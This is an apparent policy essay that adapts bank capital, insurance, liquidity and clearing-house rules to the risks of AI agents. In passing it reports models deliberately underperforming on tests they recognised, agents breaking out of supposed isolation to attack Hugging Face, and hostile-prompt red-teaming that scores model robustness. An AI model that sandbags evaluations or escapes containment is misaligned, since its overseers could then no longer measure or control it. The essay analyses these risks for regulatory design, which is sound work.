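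SAMA's *Illustrative Risk Weights Calculated Under the Internal Ratings-Based (IRB) Approach* (2022), a table from the Saudi central bank, gives the example loan a risk weight of 82.06% if it runs for two and a half years. With the minimum capital ratio of 8%, the bank needs about $65,600 of capital for the loan, 16 times the expected loss. The formula subtracts the $4,000 expected loss from the $56,000 that the loan costs on average in the worst year, then increases the result by about a quarter because the loan lasts longer than a year.

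The bank can use this $65,600 to cover any loss, including one unrelated to the loan. Each extra dollar of cash lowers the capital requirement by exactly one dollar. Economists write this property as ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m, where ρ(X) is the capital that a position X requires and m is the extra cash.

### Expected harm from one agent

Nagaraj and Lee adapt the loan formula to a single agent:

expected harm = probability of harmful action × severity × blast radius

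The calculation applies to one episode, such as a customer session or a run of purchases. If each step has a probability h of being harmful and the episode has T steps, the probability of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Severity depends on how much of the damage the owner can detect in time and repair. Blast radius is how much money and how many records or systems an action can reach. It includes permissions that the agent rarely uses but an attacker could exploit, much as exposure at default (EAD) includes unused credit.

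Suppose h is 0.001 for a purchasing agent. The probability of at least one harmful action is 9.5% over 100 steps and 18.1% over 200. Doubling the steps multiplies the probability by only 1.9, so the growth is slightly less than linear, although Nagaraj and Lee call it super-linear. The probability would grow faster than linearly only if h rose during the run, for instance because one misread invoice led the agent into further mistakes.

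Suppose the agent can spend $20,000 without approval, and a bad order spends all of it. The owner notices 80% of bad orders in time and gets the money back in 75% of those cases, so it recovers 60% on average and loses 40%. The expected harm over 100 steps is 0.095 × 0.4 × $20,000, or about $760. Splitting the work into runs of 50 steps would roughly halve the expected harm per run but double the number of runs, leaving the total about the same. A human check between runs therefore helps only if it catches a bad order early enough to recover the money or stops a mistake from leading to others.

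The probability of a harmful action at each step, h, is hard to measure. An agent with an h of 0.003, three times the assumed figure, still has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 test steps without a harmful action. Its probability of causing harm over 100 steps would be 26%. Lenders can estimate default rates from decades of records, but past records are less reliable for agents because, as Nagaraj and Lee point out, attackers look for methods those records don't cover.

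An attack can worsen all three factors at once. In Nagaraj and Lee's stress-test illustration, an attack raised the chance of a harmful step from 0.4% to 18%, cut the recoverable share of the damage from 85% to 25%, and multiplied the blast radius by 2.5. The expected loss was $1,775 per session, 2.1 times the product of the three factors' averages. The 99.9% quantile of the loss was $373,084, 210 times the expected loss.

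The factor of 210 would be less alarming than it looks even if the inputs were not invented. It describes a single session, and the ratio of actual to expected loss is large for almost any rare event. If the borrower in the earlier example defaults, the bank loses $400,000, which is 100 times the expected loss on that loan.

### Harm without a common unit

Separate stress-test limits for lost money, exposed records and broken rules made sense because there is no agreed way to convert one of these harms into another. But capital requires only that the owner's liabilities be payable in money, and most of them are.

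Banks already hold capital against some of the losses an AI agent could cause. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* sets capital requirements for losses from failed processes, people and systems, including fines and private settlements. Its categories cover breaches of privacy, stolen information, personal injury claims and model errors. If a bank's agent leaked customer records, the cost would fall under these categories. The bank would count what it had paid and would not have to decide what a record is worth.

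The requirement is a poor measure of the risk from agents. It starts from an indicator of the bank's size, based mainly on its income and certain expenses. A bank with an indicator of €35 billion must hold €5.37 billion in capital, adjusted up or down for its losses over the previous ten years. The indicator excludes staff costs, so a bank could replace a thousand clerks with agents without immediately changing its requirement. The requirement would rise only after the agents had caused losses, and might not rise even then in some countries, because national supervisors may choose not to apply the adjustment.

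Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, try to price an agent's actions before any loss occurs. They score each action in the agent's log for irreversibility, blast radius, uncertainty, timing and how clearly the agent caused the result. Irreversibility multiplies the rest of the score, so an action that only reads data counts as harmless. Fixed rules then combine the scores with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of an insurance contract to give a loss in dollars. Experts who checked 300 results accepted 295 unchanged. In a simulated portfolio, the average pricing error was $569, compared with $17,700 when every customer of the same product paid the same price.

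This is decent evidence that agent losses can be expressed in dollars, but weaker evidence that the amounts are right. There is no long record of real insurance claims against agents, so Xu and colleagues had to test their prices against losses that their own rules assigned.

Courts also set monetary values on injury and lost privacy, usually after the event. It is less certain who would pay for harm caused by agents. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes proposals to hold developers liable for defective products or make them give up unjust profits, but notes that no established legal doctrine covers the failures of autonomous agents. An owner can't size a reserve well without knowing whether the developer, the deployer or the owner will have to pay.

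The lack of a common unit is therefore a weaker obstacle than Nagaraj and Lee suggest, as long as the aim is to keep the owner solvent. It is still a real obstacle to measuring what the victims have suffered. Capital covers only the settlement, and a patient whose records have leaked may value her privacy at far more than that.

### Containment does not work like a reserve

Nagaraj and Lee think the closest thing agents have to capital is containment, meaning human review, rollback, narrow permissions, spending caps and shutdown switches. These measures can't substitute for one another. For example, a backup can restore a deleted file, which human review can't do, but it can't stop a payment.

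Their effects don't add up as dollars do, either. Suppose harmful orders would cost a company $10,000 a month, and a reviewer catches 90% of them. The first reviewer saves $9,000. A second reviewer who catches 90% of what the first missed saves only $900. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, a unit of review capacity reduced the loss in a bad session by $4,056 when there was little review, and by only $589 when there was already a lot.

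These differences show that containment isn't capital, but they don't rule out capital for agents. Banks also use containment, and their measures are no easier to substitute for one another. Credit checks lower the probability of default, collateral lowers the loss given default, and lending limits lower the exposure. For agents, review, rollback and spending caps act on the corresponding terms of the expected-harm formula. A bank then holds capital against the losses these measures don't prevent, and the owner of a purchasing agent could do the same.

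A supervisor can require a bank to hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets, but it can't require an agent's owner to have 8% containment. Nagaraj and Lee would instead have the supervisor identify all the combinations of measures that keep each kind of harm within its limit, and let the owner choose the cheapest.

Containment also restricts what an agent can do, whereas capital costs a bank money but leaves its staff free to do their jobs. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the search for the tightest set of restrictions that still lets the agent finish its task. A furniture maker that capped each of its agent's orders at $500 would be quite safe, but the agent could no longer buy timber in bulk. Some restrictions allow an agent to work with less supervision. For example, the coding tool Codex CLI can work without asking for approval because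 a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, limits the damage it can do.

### Why irreversible harm calls for prevention

The strongest claim in Nagaraj and Lee's first chapter is that no amount of review or rollback can make some agents acceptable. Their theorem concerns an agent that can cause irreversible losses of at least θ dollars, with probability p per session. The owner wants the average loss over the worst sessions, a share 1 − τ of the total, to stay below a limit. Without prevention, that average can't fall below

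θ × p/(1 − τ)

which has the same form as the loss floor for agents that share a model, and holds under the same condition. In their example θ is $50,000, p is about 0.59%, and the owner looks at the worst 1% of sessions. Irreversible losses are frequent enough to fill about 59% of those sessions, so the average is at least $29,700. The owner's limit is $2,500.

Prevention makes the action impossible for the agent. The owner can withhold the permission, or send irreversible actions through a separate system that needs its own authorisation. In Nagaraj and Lee's worked solution, the cheapest acceptable design prevents about 99% of the irreversible actions, even though prevention is the most expensive measure per unit.

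The theorem assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, as does Nagaraj and Lee's claim about monitoring and long-run disasters. They concede that if review stops such actions with probability q, the floor is multiplied by 1 − q. Review that stops 90% of them would lower it from $29,700 to $2,970, close to the $2,500 limit. But the floor is only a minimum. Most of the simulated losses were well above $50,000, and the average over the worst sessions was about $148,000. Review would have to stop about 98% of the irreversible actions to bring that average down to the limit, assuming it is as likely to miss a large one as a small one.

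The assumption holds for a purchasing agent that pays by instant transfer, but not if every payment waits in a queue until an employee approves it. Yet a queue that the agent can't bypass is also a separate authorisation, which Nagaraj and Lee recommend as prevention. Under either name, the practical advice is to check the action before it takes effect.

A high volume of sessions strengthens the case for prevention. When Nagaraj and Lee let review block some irreversible transfers, about 6.6 in every 10,000 sessions still ended in one, which would mean 660 a year at a million sessions. A bank supervisor who accepts a one-in-a-thousand annual risk of failure accepts, on average, one failure per bank every thousand years. The same tolerance applied to each of a million agent sessions a year would allow about 1,000 disasters annually.

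A more serious problem is that the simulation's irreversible catastrophe is a loss of money, typically a transfer of about $80,000 that the owner can't get back. A bank also permanently loses the 40% of a bad loan that it fails to recover, and capital exists to cover that loss. The theorem shows that review and rollback may be unable to meet the owner's limit, but it doesn't show that money can't cover the loss. At 660 transfers a year of at least $50,000 each, the owner would lose at least $33 million a year. It would prevent the transfers because covering the losses would be too expensive, even though it would be possible.

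The argument is much stronger for a leaked dataset or an injured patient, because payment cannot make the data private again or undo the injury. Only prevention spares the victim in these cases, and it may not need to cover many actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions between people and agents, and the software company Cosmic reports that only 0.8% of the actions in the study appeared to be irreversible. Requiring approval for that share of actions would preserve most of the benefit of automation. However, almost half of the agents' tool calls were in software engineering, so the share of irreversible actions could be much higher for agents that make payments or manage prescriptions.

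Xu and colleagues propose checking an action when the expected loss avoided is greater than the cost of the check. If one order in a thousand is fraudulent and a check costs $5, a $20,000 order is worth checking because its expected loss is $20, but a $1,000 order is not, because its expected loss is $1. When applied to the logs of 1,000 real coding tasks, controls of this type cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, though the losses were again assigned by rules. Accurate insurance prices alone did not reduce these losses, because insurance only moves a loss to someone else. This method works badly for leaks and injuries because it counts only the amount someone can claim.

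### Harms that capital can still cover

Capital suits a harm if money can fully compensate the victim and someone can estimate how large the losses might be. The harm in the first row of the table easily meets both conditions, but the harm in the last row does not.

| Harm | What capital can do | What the owner also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of $300 to the wrong customer | Cover the whole loss | Ordinary bookkeeping checks |
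| $80,000 sent to a fraudster | Cover the whole loss, if the reserve is large enough | A limit on how much the agent can send in a day |
| Leak of 40,000 medical records | Pay for fines, warnings to patients and settlements | No access to records that the task doesn't require |
| Wrong dose that injures a patient | Pay damages | Approval by a pharmacist before anyone dispenses the drug |

A capital requirement would do some good even in the last two rows, because it gives the owner more to lose. Suppose a company with $200,000 of assets runs an agent that has a 2% chance each year of causing $2 million of harm. The company could spend $15,000 a year to remove the risk, which would prevent $40,000 of expected harm. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so it would reduce its own expected losses by only $4,000 a year and would probably not bother. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.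 If it had to hold $2 million of capital, it would bear the full $40,000 expected loss and have a good reason to spend the $15,000.

A capital requirement stops working when the harm is larger than anyone could pay for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether the leading AI developers would be judgment-proof if they owed about $20 billion in damages, and suggests that insurers could feasibly cover all or most of that sum. If an agent could cause ten times as much damage, a requirement to hold enough capital would in practice be a ban, even if all the harm were financial.

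## Safety buffers, insurance and reserve capacity as substitutes

A regulator could ask for a different kind of reserve, since a furniture maker has no capital requirement to raise. The developer of model A could do more safety work before release to make a failure less likely. The companies that run the agents could buy insurance or leave a deposit, so that there is money to pay for any harm an agent does. They could also keep enough trained staff and spare models to continue buying supplies without model A.

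### Safety work

Mehta proposes the most detailed requirement of this kind, starting with the models that AI laboratories use internally. Each model gets three scores, and bad scores lead to tighter controls.

Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system in the sector so far. R is the model's reach, where 1 matches the most widely deployed model.

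Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) adds up the hours that experts have spent attacking the model to find its weaknesses:

CRTH = sum of (hours × independence × access)

A tester who can examine the model's internals has an access weight of 1, and one who can only use the model as an ordinary customer would has a weight of 0.2.

The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1. It measures how consistently the model refuses harmful requests, follows its rules and uses its tools with restraint when testers give it hostile prompts and long tasks. Mehta doesn't specify how to combine these results.

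The worked example is Model X, an imaginary research agent with about 400 users in one laboratory and write access to a software pipeline that feeds the laboratory's products. C is 3 × 10²⁶ operations, A is about 0.70 and R is about 0.15, which gives an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the laboratory has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so A could be as high as 0.85 and R as high as 0.25. Mehta uses these upper estimates, which raise ECAR to 6.4 × 10²⁵ and put Model X above the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵.

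Mehta blames this on the laboratory's partial disclosure of the model's tools, which affects A. However, even if A were known to be exactly 0.70, the upper estimate for R would still give a score of 5.25 × 10²⁵. Settling R at 0.15 would lower the score to 3.8 × 10²⁵, so the uncertainty about reach matters more.

Three teams have tested Model X:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
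|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. To close the gap, the laboratory's own team would need another 1,373 hours, while the institute would need 1,030, or 412 if the laboratory gave it full access. The formula therefore gives laboratories a reason to grant outsiders such access.

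Model X also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the required 0.75, because its behaviour gets worse on long tasks. The laboratory must therefore restrict the model's network access, stop it from writing to the pipeline until an independent audit, add no users or tools, and pay for an independent evaluation. All the thresholds are illustrative.

The requirements Mehta calls buffers work more like risk weights than like capital. If Model X does harm, the 588 hours of testing can't be used to repair the damage. But unlike capital, testing may catch a fault before it causes harm that money can't undo.

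### What the multiplication hides

Because ECAR multiplies its factors, a very capable model in a sealed test environment scores almost zero. That score is reasonable only if the environment stays sealed. OpenAI's agents were supposedly isolated when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and a score based on their intended reach would have been lowest just before they broke out.

Mehta therefore sets a small minimum R for any model above a capability threshold, and rescores a model whenever its reach changes. With Model X's compute and the upper estimate of its autonomy, a minimum of 0.05 gives a sealed copy of the model an ECAR of 1.3 × 10²⁵, which is too low for the strictest tier. The minimum would have to be almost 0.2 to put the sealed copy in that tier.

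Like the AI Act's compute threshold, ECAR also misses the invoice library, which has no training compute and so scores zero.

### Gaming the scores

Banks have long gamed measures like this. Many large banks calculate risk weights with their own models, and choosing favourable assumptions reduces the capital they need. The latest Basel reforms include an output floor, under which a bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. If the standard formula gives $100 billion and the bank's own models give $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. At a capital ratio of 8%, it needs $5.8 billion of capital instead of $4.8 billion.

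A laboratory has the same incentive to understate autonomy and reach. Mehta would publish standard tables for scoring A and R, require laboratories to disclose both their own score and the standard one, and have outside auditors check the inputs. The standard score would be the floor, though Mehta proposes no percentage for AI.

Copying banking's 72.5% floor would be a mistake. Suppose the laboratory scored Model X at 2 × 10²⁵ and the standard tables gave 6.4 × 10²⁵. The floor would be 72.5% of the standard score, or 4.6 × 10²⁵, which would put Model X just below the strictest tier. In banking, a discount from the standard formula does limited damage because a slightly lower score means slightly less capital. With tiers, the discount can remove a whole set of controls, so a supervisor should use the full standard score.

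Laboratories could game the other two scores as well. A laboratory could easily add hours by testing the same weaknesses again, which is why Mehta would discount duplicated work. It could also hire contractors who depend on it for most of their income but still count as fairly independent. As with a stress test, a laboratory could train its model for the robustness test, or the model might recognise the test. Mehta notes that some models have deliberately underperformed on tests they recognised.

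### Is there a cycle to lean against?

Banks tend to lend too freely in booms and too cautiously in busts. Basel III therefore has a countercyclical capital buffer, normally up to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. National authorities raise it while credit is growing fast and cut it when trouble starts, so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. The Bank of England, for example, cut the UK buffer from 1% to zero in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

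The usual guide is the credit-to-GDP gap, the ratio of private debt to GDP minus its long-run trend. Basel guidance suggests no buffer if the gap is 2 percentage points or less, the full 2.5% if it is 10 or more, and a proportionate figure in between. If debt is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 points and the suggested buffer is 1.25%. Authorities may choose another figure, but they must take the guide into account.

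Mehta's equivalent is the Capability Surge Index, which measures how fast total ECAR is growing across the most important laboratories over weeks to a few quarters. It also reflects models crossing danger thresholds and how quickly scores on standard agent tests are rising. Controls would tighten when the index surged and relax when it fell. Mehta gives no formula for turning the index into a requirement, and concedes that it doesn't distinguish real progress from competitive racing. The credit gap similarly doesn't distinguish a dangerous boom from healthy growth in lending. With either measure, the authority at least has to defend its decision in public against a known figure.

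The analogy is weak because capability has no obvious bust. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, task length grows eightfold in a year at a constant growth rate. If ECAR also grew at a constant rate, the index would stay flat and the controls would not tighten, even as the models became far more capable.

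Mehta recognises that AI capability may never fall, and defines the cycle by changes in how fast it grows. But if growth slowed, the rule would relax controls on the most capable models yet built. When a bank supervisor releases a buffer, the capital absorbs losses that have already occurred, whereas relaxing an AI control doesn't absorb any losses. Mehta defends relaxing controls mainly on political grounds, arguing that rules that sometimes loosen may be more likely to survive a change of government.

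The index could also miss a real surge because autonomy and reach are relative scores. If every laboratory doubled its models' reach in the same quarter, each R would stay the same. The danger thresholds and agent tests might reveal a jump in autonomy, but probably not one in reach.

A better rule would tie the basic controls to how capable and widely used models are, and would never relax them just because growth had slowed. Speed would still matter when models arrived faster than anyone could test them. If independent testers could supply 2,000 weighted hours a quarter and each top-tier model needed 1,000, they could clear two models a quarter. If four were due, two would have to wait.

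### What insurers will cover

A government could require every agent's owner to carry liability insurance, as most countries do for drivers. Victims could then collect even if the owner had little money. Insurance could also make owners more careful. The judgment-proof company in the earlier example would gain from spending $15,000 to remove the risk if an insurer charged it at least $40,000 a year for full cover beforehand and much less afterward.

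This works only if insurers are willing to sell the cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was "silent", meaning it came from ordinary policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. The lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance and so has an interest in showing that ordinary policies are inadequate, but other sources also describe insurers pulling back.

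Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to their general liability policies. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three forms. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation). Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to finished products and completed work. *The coverage gap*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that WR Berkley proposed a broader exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG asked for permission to use exclusions but said it had no immediate plans to use them.

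*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions were also spreading by November through policies that cover professional mistakes. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally as saying that most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies. Her company wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk.

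In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 14 insurance products that publicly claim to cover AI risks, though they examined marketing and public filings, not signed contracts. Trout and colleagues put the highest limit for a standalone policy at $50 million, and say the largest companies will need 10 to 100 times as much. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that customers can pay to extend some professional policies to cover an AI that orders too much inventory, an extension that would suit the furniture maker well.

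Insurers may also supervise agents. The insurer Armilla tests a customer's models before it offers cover, and avoids anything related to medical diagnosis. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes a start-up called Harbor, which plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. An insurer that can block a payment does more for safety than one that only pays claims, but it also becomes another system that many agents depend on.

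### Why shared models strain insurers

Suppose an insurer covers the 600 companies that use model A. Each has a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000, so the insurer expects to pay $600,000 a year, or $1,000 per company. If the losses are independent, $1.5 million is enough to pay every claim in all but about one year in 2,000. If all the losses come from a single fault in A, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100, on average, and $60 million in the other.

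The insurer must have enough money available to pay claims. If investors want a 10% annual return on the money they put at risk, that return adds $250 to each premium when losses are independent and $10,000 when they are shared. The premium therefore rises from $1,250 to $11,000, although the average loss is $1,000 in both cases. Few companies would pay that much for the cover.

According to aicentral, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an upstream failure that led to thousands of claims at once. Leung and colleagues found no publicly offered product that covers this kind of accumulated loss.

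Insurers respond by setting low coverage limits and excluding failures of the underlying model. Trout and colleagues recommend this exclusion for now, and it is a sensible way for an insurer to stay solvent. But the policy then covers a company's own mistakes and leaves out the common exposure that justifies macroprudential rules. The exclusion may also be hard to apply, because without good logs nobody can tell whether an error came from the model or from the customer's setup.

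The risk may be smaller than market concentration suggests. Trout and colleagues note that developers offer several model families with different weaknesses, and that most application developers keep a backup from another provider. Backups help in an outage if they have enough capacity for everyone who switches to them, but they help less with a fault that nobody notices until the agents have placed hundreds of wrong orders.

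Investors, a pool of insurers or a government could take on the largest losses. A catastrophe bond pays the insurer, at its investors' expense, if a defined event occurs. Leung and colleagues point out that nobody has found a suitable event for AI. A bond that paid out only after an outage would have paid nothing for the faulty update that made model A confuse single items with boxes, because A kept running. A pool of insurers could share the losses, but it would need rules to avoid attracting only the riskiest companies. A government could cover losses above some very high figure, as the United States does for terrorism. Leung and colleagues think this would solve the capacity problem but encourage carelessness the most, so insurers and owners would have to bear a large first loss.

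Compulsory insurance could make a crisis worse. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers abruptly stopped covering terrorism, which halted large construction projects and grounded airlines until governments intervened. If the law required every agent to have insurance and insurers withdrew after a disaster, even companies with sound agents would have to switch them off. Such a law would need a public insurer ready to take over, or a grace period during which agents could run without cover.

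### Bonds and deposits

Owners could also secure money for victims in advance. With a surety bond, another company promises to pay victims up to a fixed sum if the owner doesn't, then claims the money back from the owner. With escrow, a neutral party holds the owner's own cash. Xu and colleagues mention a 2025 proposal by Hu and Chen for autonomous agents to post stakes in a similar way. Cecchetti and colleagues, who advise the ESRB, support the general principle that AI providers and users should have "skin in the game".

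Escrow works well for shared faults because the money is already set aside. If 600 agents fail on the same day, 600 deposits can pay out, and no insurer has to find $60 million. The drawback is cost, because a deposit that covers the full loss has to cover every order a thief could place before the owner notices. Suppose an agent can spend $20,000 on an order and places five orders an hour, and its owner takes four hours to notice a problem. A thief who took control of it could place 20 orders worth $400,000. At 10% a year, a deposit that size would cost the owner $40,000 annually.

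The owner could reduce the deposit by lowering the agent's spending limit or checking its orders more often. This is an advantage over a flat insurance premium, because the owner saves money by limiting the harm the agent can do.

A bond from the developer of A would put the cost of a shared fault on the company best able to prevent it. A $60 million bond would cover a loss of $100,000 at each of the 600 companies. Developers would probably resist, since they already refuse open-ended liability for what customers do with their models. A fixed sum may be easier to agree on, but the developer would pass at least part of the cost on to customers.

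### Enough people to keep buying

Capital doesn't guarantee that a bank has cash. A bank may own more than it owes and still be unable to pay depositors who all want their money today. The liquidity coverage ratio therefore requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals:

liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 days ≥ 100%

A bank might have $1 billion of stable household deposits and $400 million of less stable company deposits. If the rules assume that 5% of the household deposits and 40% of the company deposits leave within 30 days, the outflow is $210 million. If the bank expects to receive $90 million in that time, it needs $120 million of liquid assets. In a crisis it may use these assets, even if the remainder covers less than 100% of the net outflow.

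For agents, the equivalent of a cash shortage is the sudden loss of a model. The developer might withdraw model A because of a dangerous fault, or a regulator might order its withdrawal. Both will be more reluctant to act if 600 companies would then be unable to buy anything, so spare capacity also makes it easier to shut down a faulty model.

The furniture maker's agent places 40 orders in an eight-hour day. Assume that 10 of them can wait a couple of weeks, that a trained employee needs 30 minutes to place an order by hand, and that checking an order drafted by model B takes six minutes. Each employee can spend six hours a day on this work.

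| Situation after A disappears | Orders a day | Staff hours a day | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B drafts urgent orders and staff check them | 30 | 3 | 1 |
| Staff place urgent orders by hand | 30 | 15 | 3 |
| Staff place all orders by hand | 40 | 20 | 4 |

So the furniture maker needs one reviewer if B is available, and three trained buyers if B isn't. It needs a fourth if A is unavailable for more than a couple of weeks, because it then has to place the postponed orders too.

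A supervisor could turn this into a ratio by dividing the staff hours available by the staff hours needed. Suppose the company has one trained buyer with four spare hours a day. Its ratio is 4 ÷ 3, or 133%, with B, which passes, and 4 ÷ 15, or 27%, without B. In the earlier stress test, B lacked capacity for 140 of the 540 companies that planned to switch to it, and each of those 140 might have reported 133%. The rule should therefore count a fallback model only if its provider has reserved capacity for that customer that remains available when other customers want it too.

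Companies could save money by sharing staff. If all 600 users of A kept three buyers of their own, they would need 1,800 people. In the stress test, only 200 companies were left unable to order. Each needed 15 hours of work a day for its urgent orders, which a shared pool of 500 buyers could have handled. But buyers are harder to share than banks' cash, because a buyer who knows timber may be little use to a hospital. The pool would also be far too small if B failed on the same day as A.

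A central bank can lend cash to a bank within hours, but nobody can train buyers that quickly. Their skills will also fade if an agent does all the work. The furniture maker could have its three buyers place the urgent orders by hand for one day every quarter, which would take 12 working days a year in total. On the first of these days, the company might well find that an order now takes them an hour instead of 30 minutes, and it would then need five buyers.

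## Central clearing and mandatory intermediaries for agent transactions

Insurance and deposits pay for harm after an agent has caused it, but a company still depends on whoever its agent deals with. In derivatives markets, a central counterparty, or clearing house, often removes that dependence by standing between the two sides of a trade. Researchers at Google DeepMind want agents to deal with each other through controlled gateways, and payment companies are already building their own. But most of what an intermediary could do for agents doesn't require a central counterparty.

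### How a clearing house works

In 2009 the G20 governments agreed that standardised derivatives should go through clearing houses. *Clearing risks in OTC derivatives markets* (2018), an article in the BIS's quarterly review, estimates that the cleared share of interest rate derivatives rose from around 20% in 2010 to at least 60% in 2017.

Suppose Bank A agrees to pay Bank B if interest rates rise. The clearing house replaces this contract with two: A now owes the clearing house, and the clearing house owes B. B no longer has to worry about whether A can pay. The clearing house has no bet of its own, because its gains on one contract offset its losses on the other as long as both banks pay.

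The clearing house protects itself by collecting money in advance. Each bank posts initial margin, say 10, to cover what the clearing house could lose between that bank's failure and the replacement of its contracts. The amount depends on how far prices may swing, how long replacement would take and how certain the clearing house wants to be that the margin will cover its loss. If rates rise and the contract moves 4 against A, A pays 4 of variation margin, usually the same day, and the clearing house passes it to B, so debts don't build up. All members also pay into a default fund, which should be large enough to cover the failure of the largest member or members.

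If A then fails, and replacing its contracts costs 30, the clearing house would typically use this money in order:

1. A's initial margin (10)
2. A's own contribution to the default fund (3)
3. part of the clearing house's own capital (2)
4. the other members' contributions to the default fund (the remaining 15)

If the fund runs out, the clearing house can demand more cash from the surviving members or keep some of the gains it owes them.

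### When netting helps and when it doesn't

Suppose banks A, B and C owe one another money: A owes B 100, B owes C 90, and C owes A 80. The debts total 270, and no two banks can cancel debts with each other because each pair has a debt in only one direction. If all three debts go through a clearing house, A owes 100 and is due 80, so it pays 20, and B and C each receive 10. A's payment of 20 settles all 270 of debt. If A fails before paying, the clearing house is short by 20, whereas without it, B would be short by 100.

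Clearing only some contracts can increase exposure. Suppose A owes B 100 on credit derivatives and B owes A 90 on interest rate derivatives. They can offset the two debts, which leaves 10 at risk. If only the credit derivatives move to a clearing house, A owes the clearing house 100, B still owes A 90, and the two debts can no longer be offset.

Duffie and Zhu (2011), in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?*, worked out when the loss outweighs the gain. They assume N dealers who all trade K classes of contract with one another, with exposures that are independent, equally large on average and normally distributed. Clearing one class then lowers the average exposure only if

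K < N²/(4(N − 1))

For ten dealers, the limit is 100/36, or about 2.8 classes. Independent positions partly cancel out, so exposure grows with the square root of the number of positions a dealer can net. With four classes, a dealer's exposure to the nine others is 9 × √4 = 18 units. After one class moves to a clearing house, the dealer has 9 × √3 = 15.6 units of exposure to the other dealers and √9 = 3 to the clearing house, or 18.6 in total. With two classes, clearing one reduces the exposure from 12.7 to 12 units.

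Clearing all four classes through one clearing house would reduce exposure from 18 to 6, while four separate clearing houses would leave it at 12. Duffie and Zhu prove that separate clearing houses always leave more exposure than a combined one, so netting is an argument for a single large intermediary.

Real markets have hubs, which make partial clearing less useful. *Does Central Clearing Reduce Counterparty Risk in Realistic Financial Networks?* (Garratt and Zimmerman, 2015) extended the condition to networks of any shape. Suppose one big wholesaler trades with nine small firms that don't trade with each other. The paper's formula implies that clearing one of two classes raises average exposure by 18%, because the small firms have no other partners to net against. Agent markets could easily look like this if thousands of purchasing agents buy from a few large sellers. Garratt and Zimmerman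 add that clearing sometimes makes exposures less variable even when it raises the average, so a cautious regulator might still want clearing.

### The 2018 default at Nasdaq Clearing

Clearing doesn't eliminate losses, and members may have to pay for a failed trade they had nothing to do with. Einar Aas, a Norwegian trading on his own account, had bet that Nordic and German electricity prices would move closer together. In September 2018 they moved apart by 17 times the usual daily change, according to *deconstructing default*, an account from the derivatives trade body FIA. Aas couldn't meet a margin call, and Nasdaq Clearing in Sweden declared him in default the next morning.

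Nasdaq auctioned the defaulting power trader's contracts among four other members. BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018) puts the loss beyond his collateral at €114 million. Nasdaq's own capital covered the first €7 million, and the members' €166 million fund covered the other €107 million. Solsvik and Karagiannopoulos reported in *Nasdaq's Nordic clearing buffer almost fully restored after power trader's default* that members had until the following Monday to refill the fund or face default themselves.

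Nasdaq had given Aas a 50% discount on his margin because it assumed the two electricity prices would keep moving together. It also charged him nothing extra for holding a large part of a small, shrinking market. In 2021 Finansinspektionen, Sweden's financial supervisor, fined Nasdaq Clearing SEK 300 million for serious deficiencies (*Nasdaq Clearing receives warning and administrative fine of MSEK 300*, 2021). Two days later, it clarified that it hadn't established whether a margin error it had found was a cause of the 2018 loss (Finansinspektionen, 2021).

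Lehman Brothers' failure was far larger but easier to handle. Its London clearing house closed 66,390 interest rate swaps with a face value of $9 trillion and used only about a third of Lehman's margin. A clearing house needs somebody willing to take over a failed member's contracts. According to BIS, Lehman's were easier to pass to other banks because they were fairly balanced and belonged to a huge market.

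Clearing houses rarely fail outright. BIS's *CCP failures* (2018) counts three failures in 50 years, the last in Hong Kong in 1987. But a Korean clearing house had to use its members' fund in 2013 after a small broker made a trading error, and the surviving members lost more than $40 million. An AI purchasing agent could make a similar mistake by confusing single items with boxes.

### Which jobs need a clearing house

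An intermediary for agents could do five different jobs, and only one of them might call for a central counterparty.

| Job | What it means for a purchasing agent | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Confirm which company owns the agent | A gateway with a register |
| Recording | Keep proof of what the owner allowed and what the agent ordered | A gateway |
| Settlement | Move the money, or hold it until the goods arrive | A gateway linked to banks |
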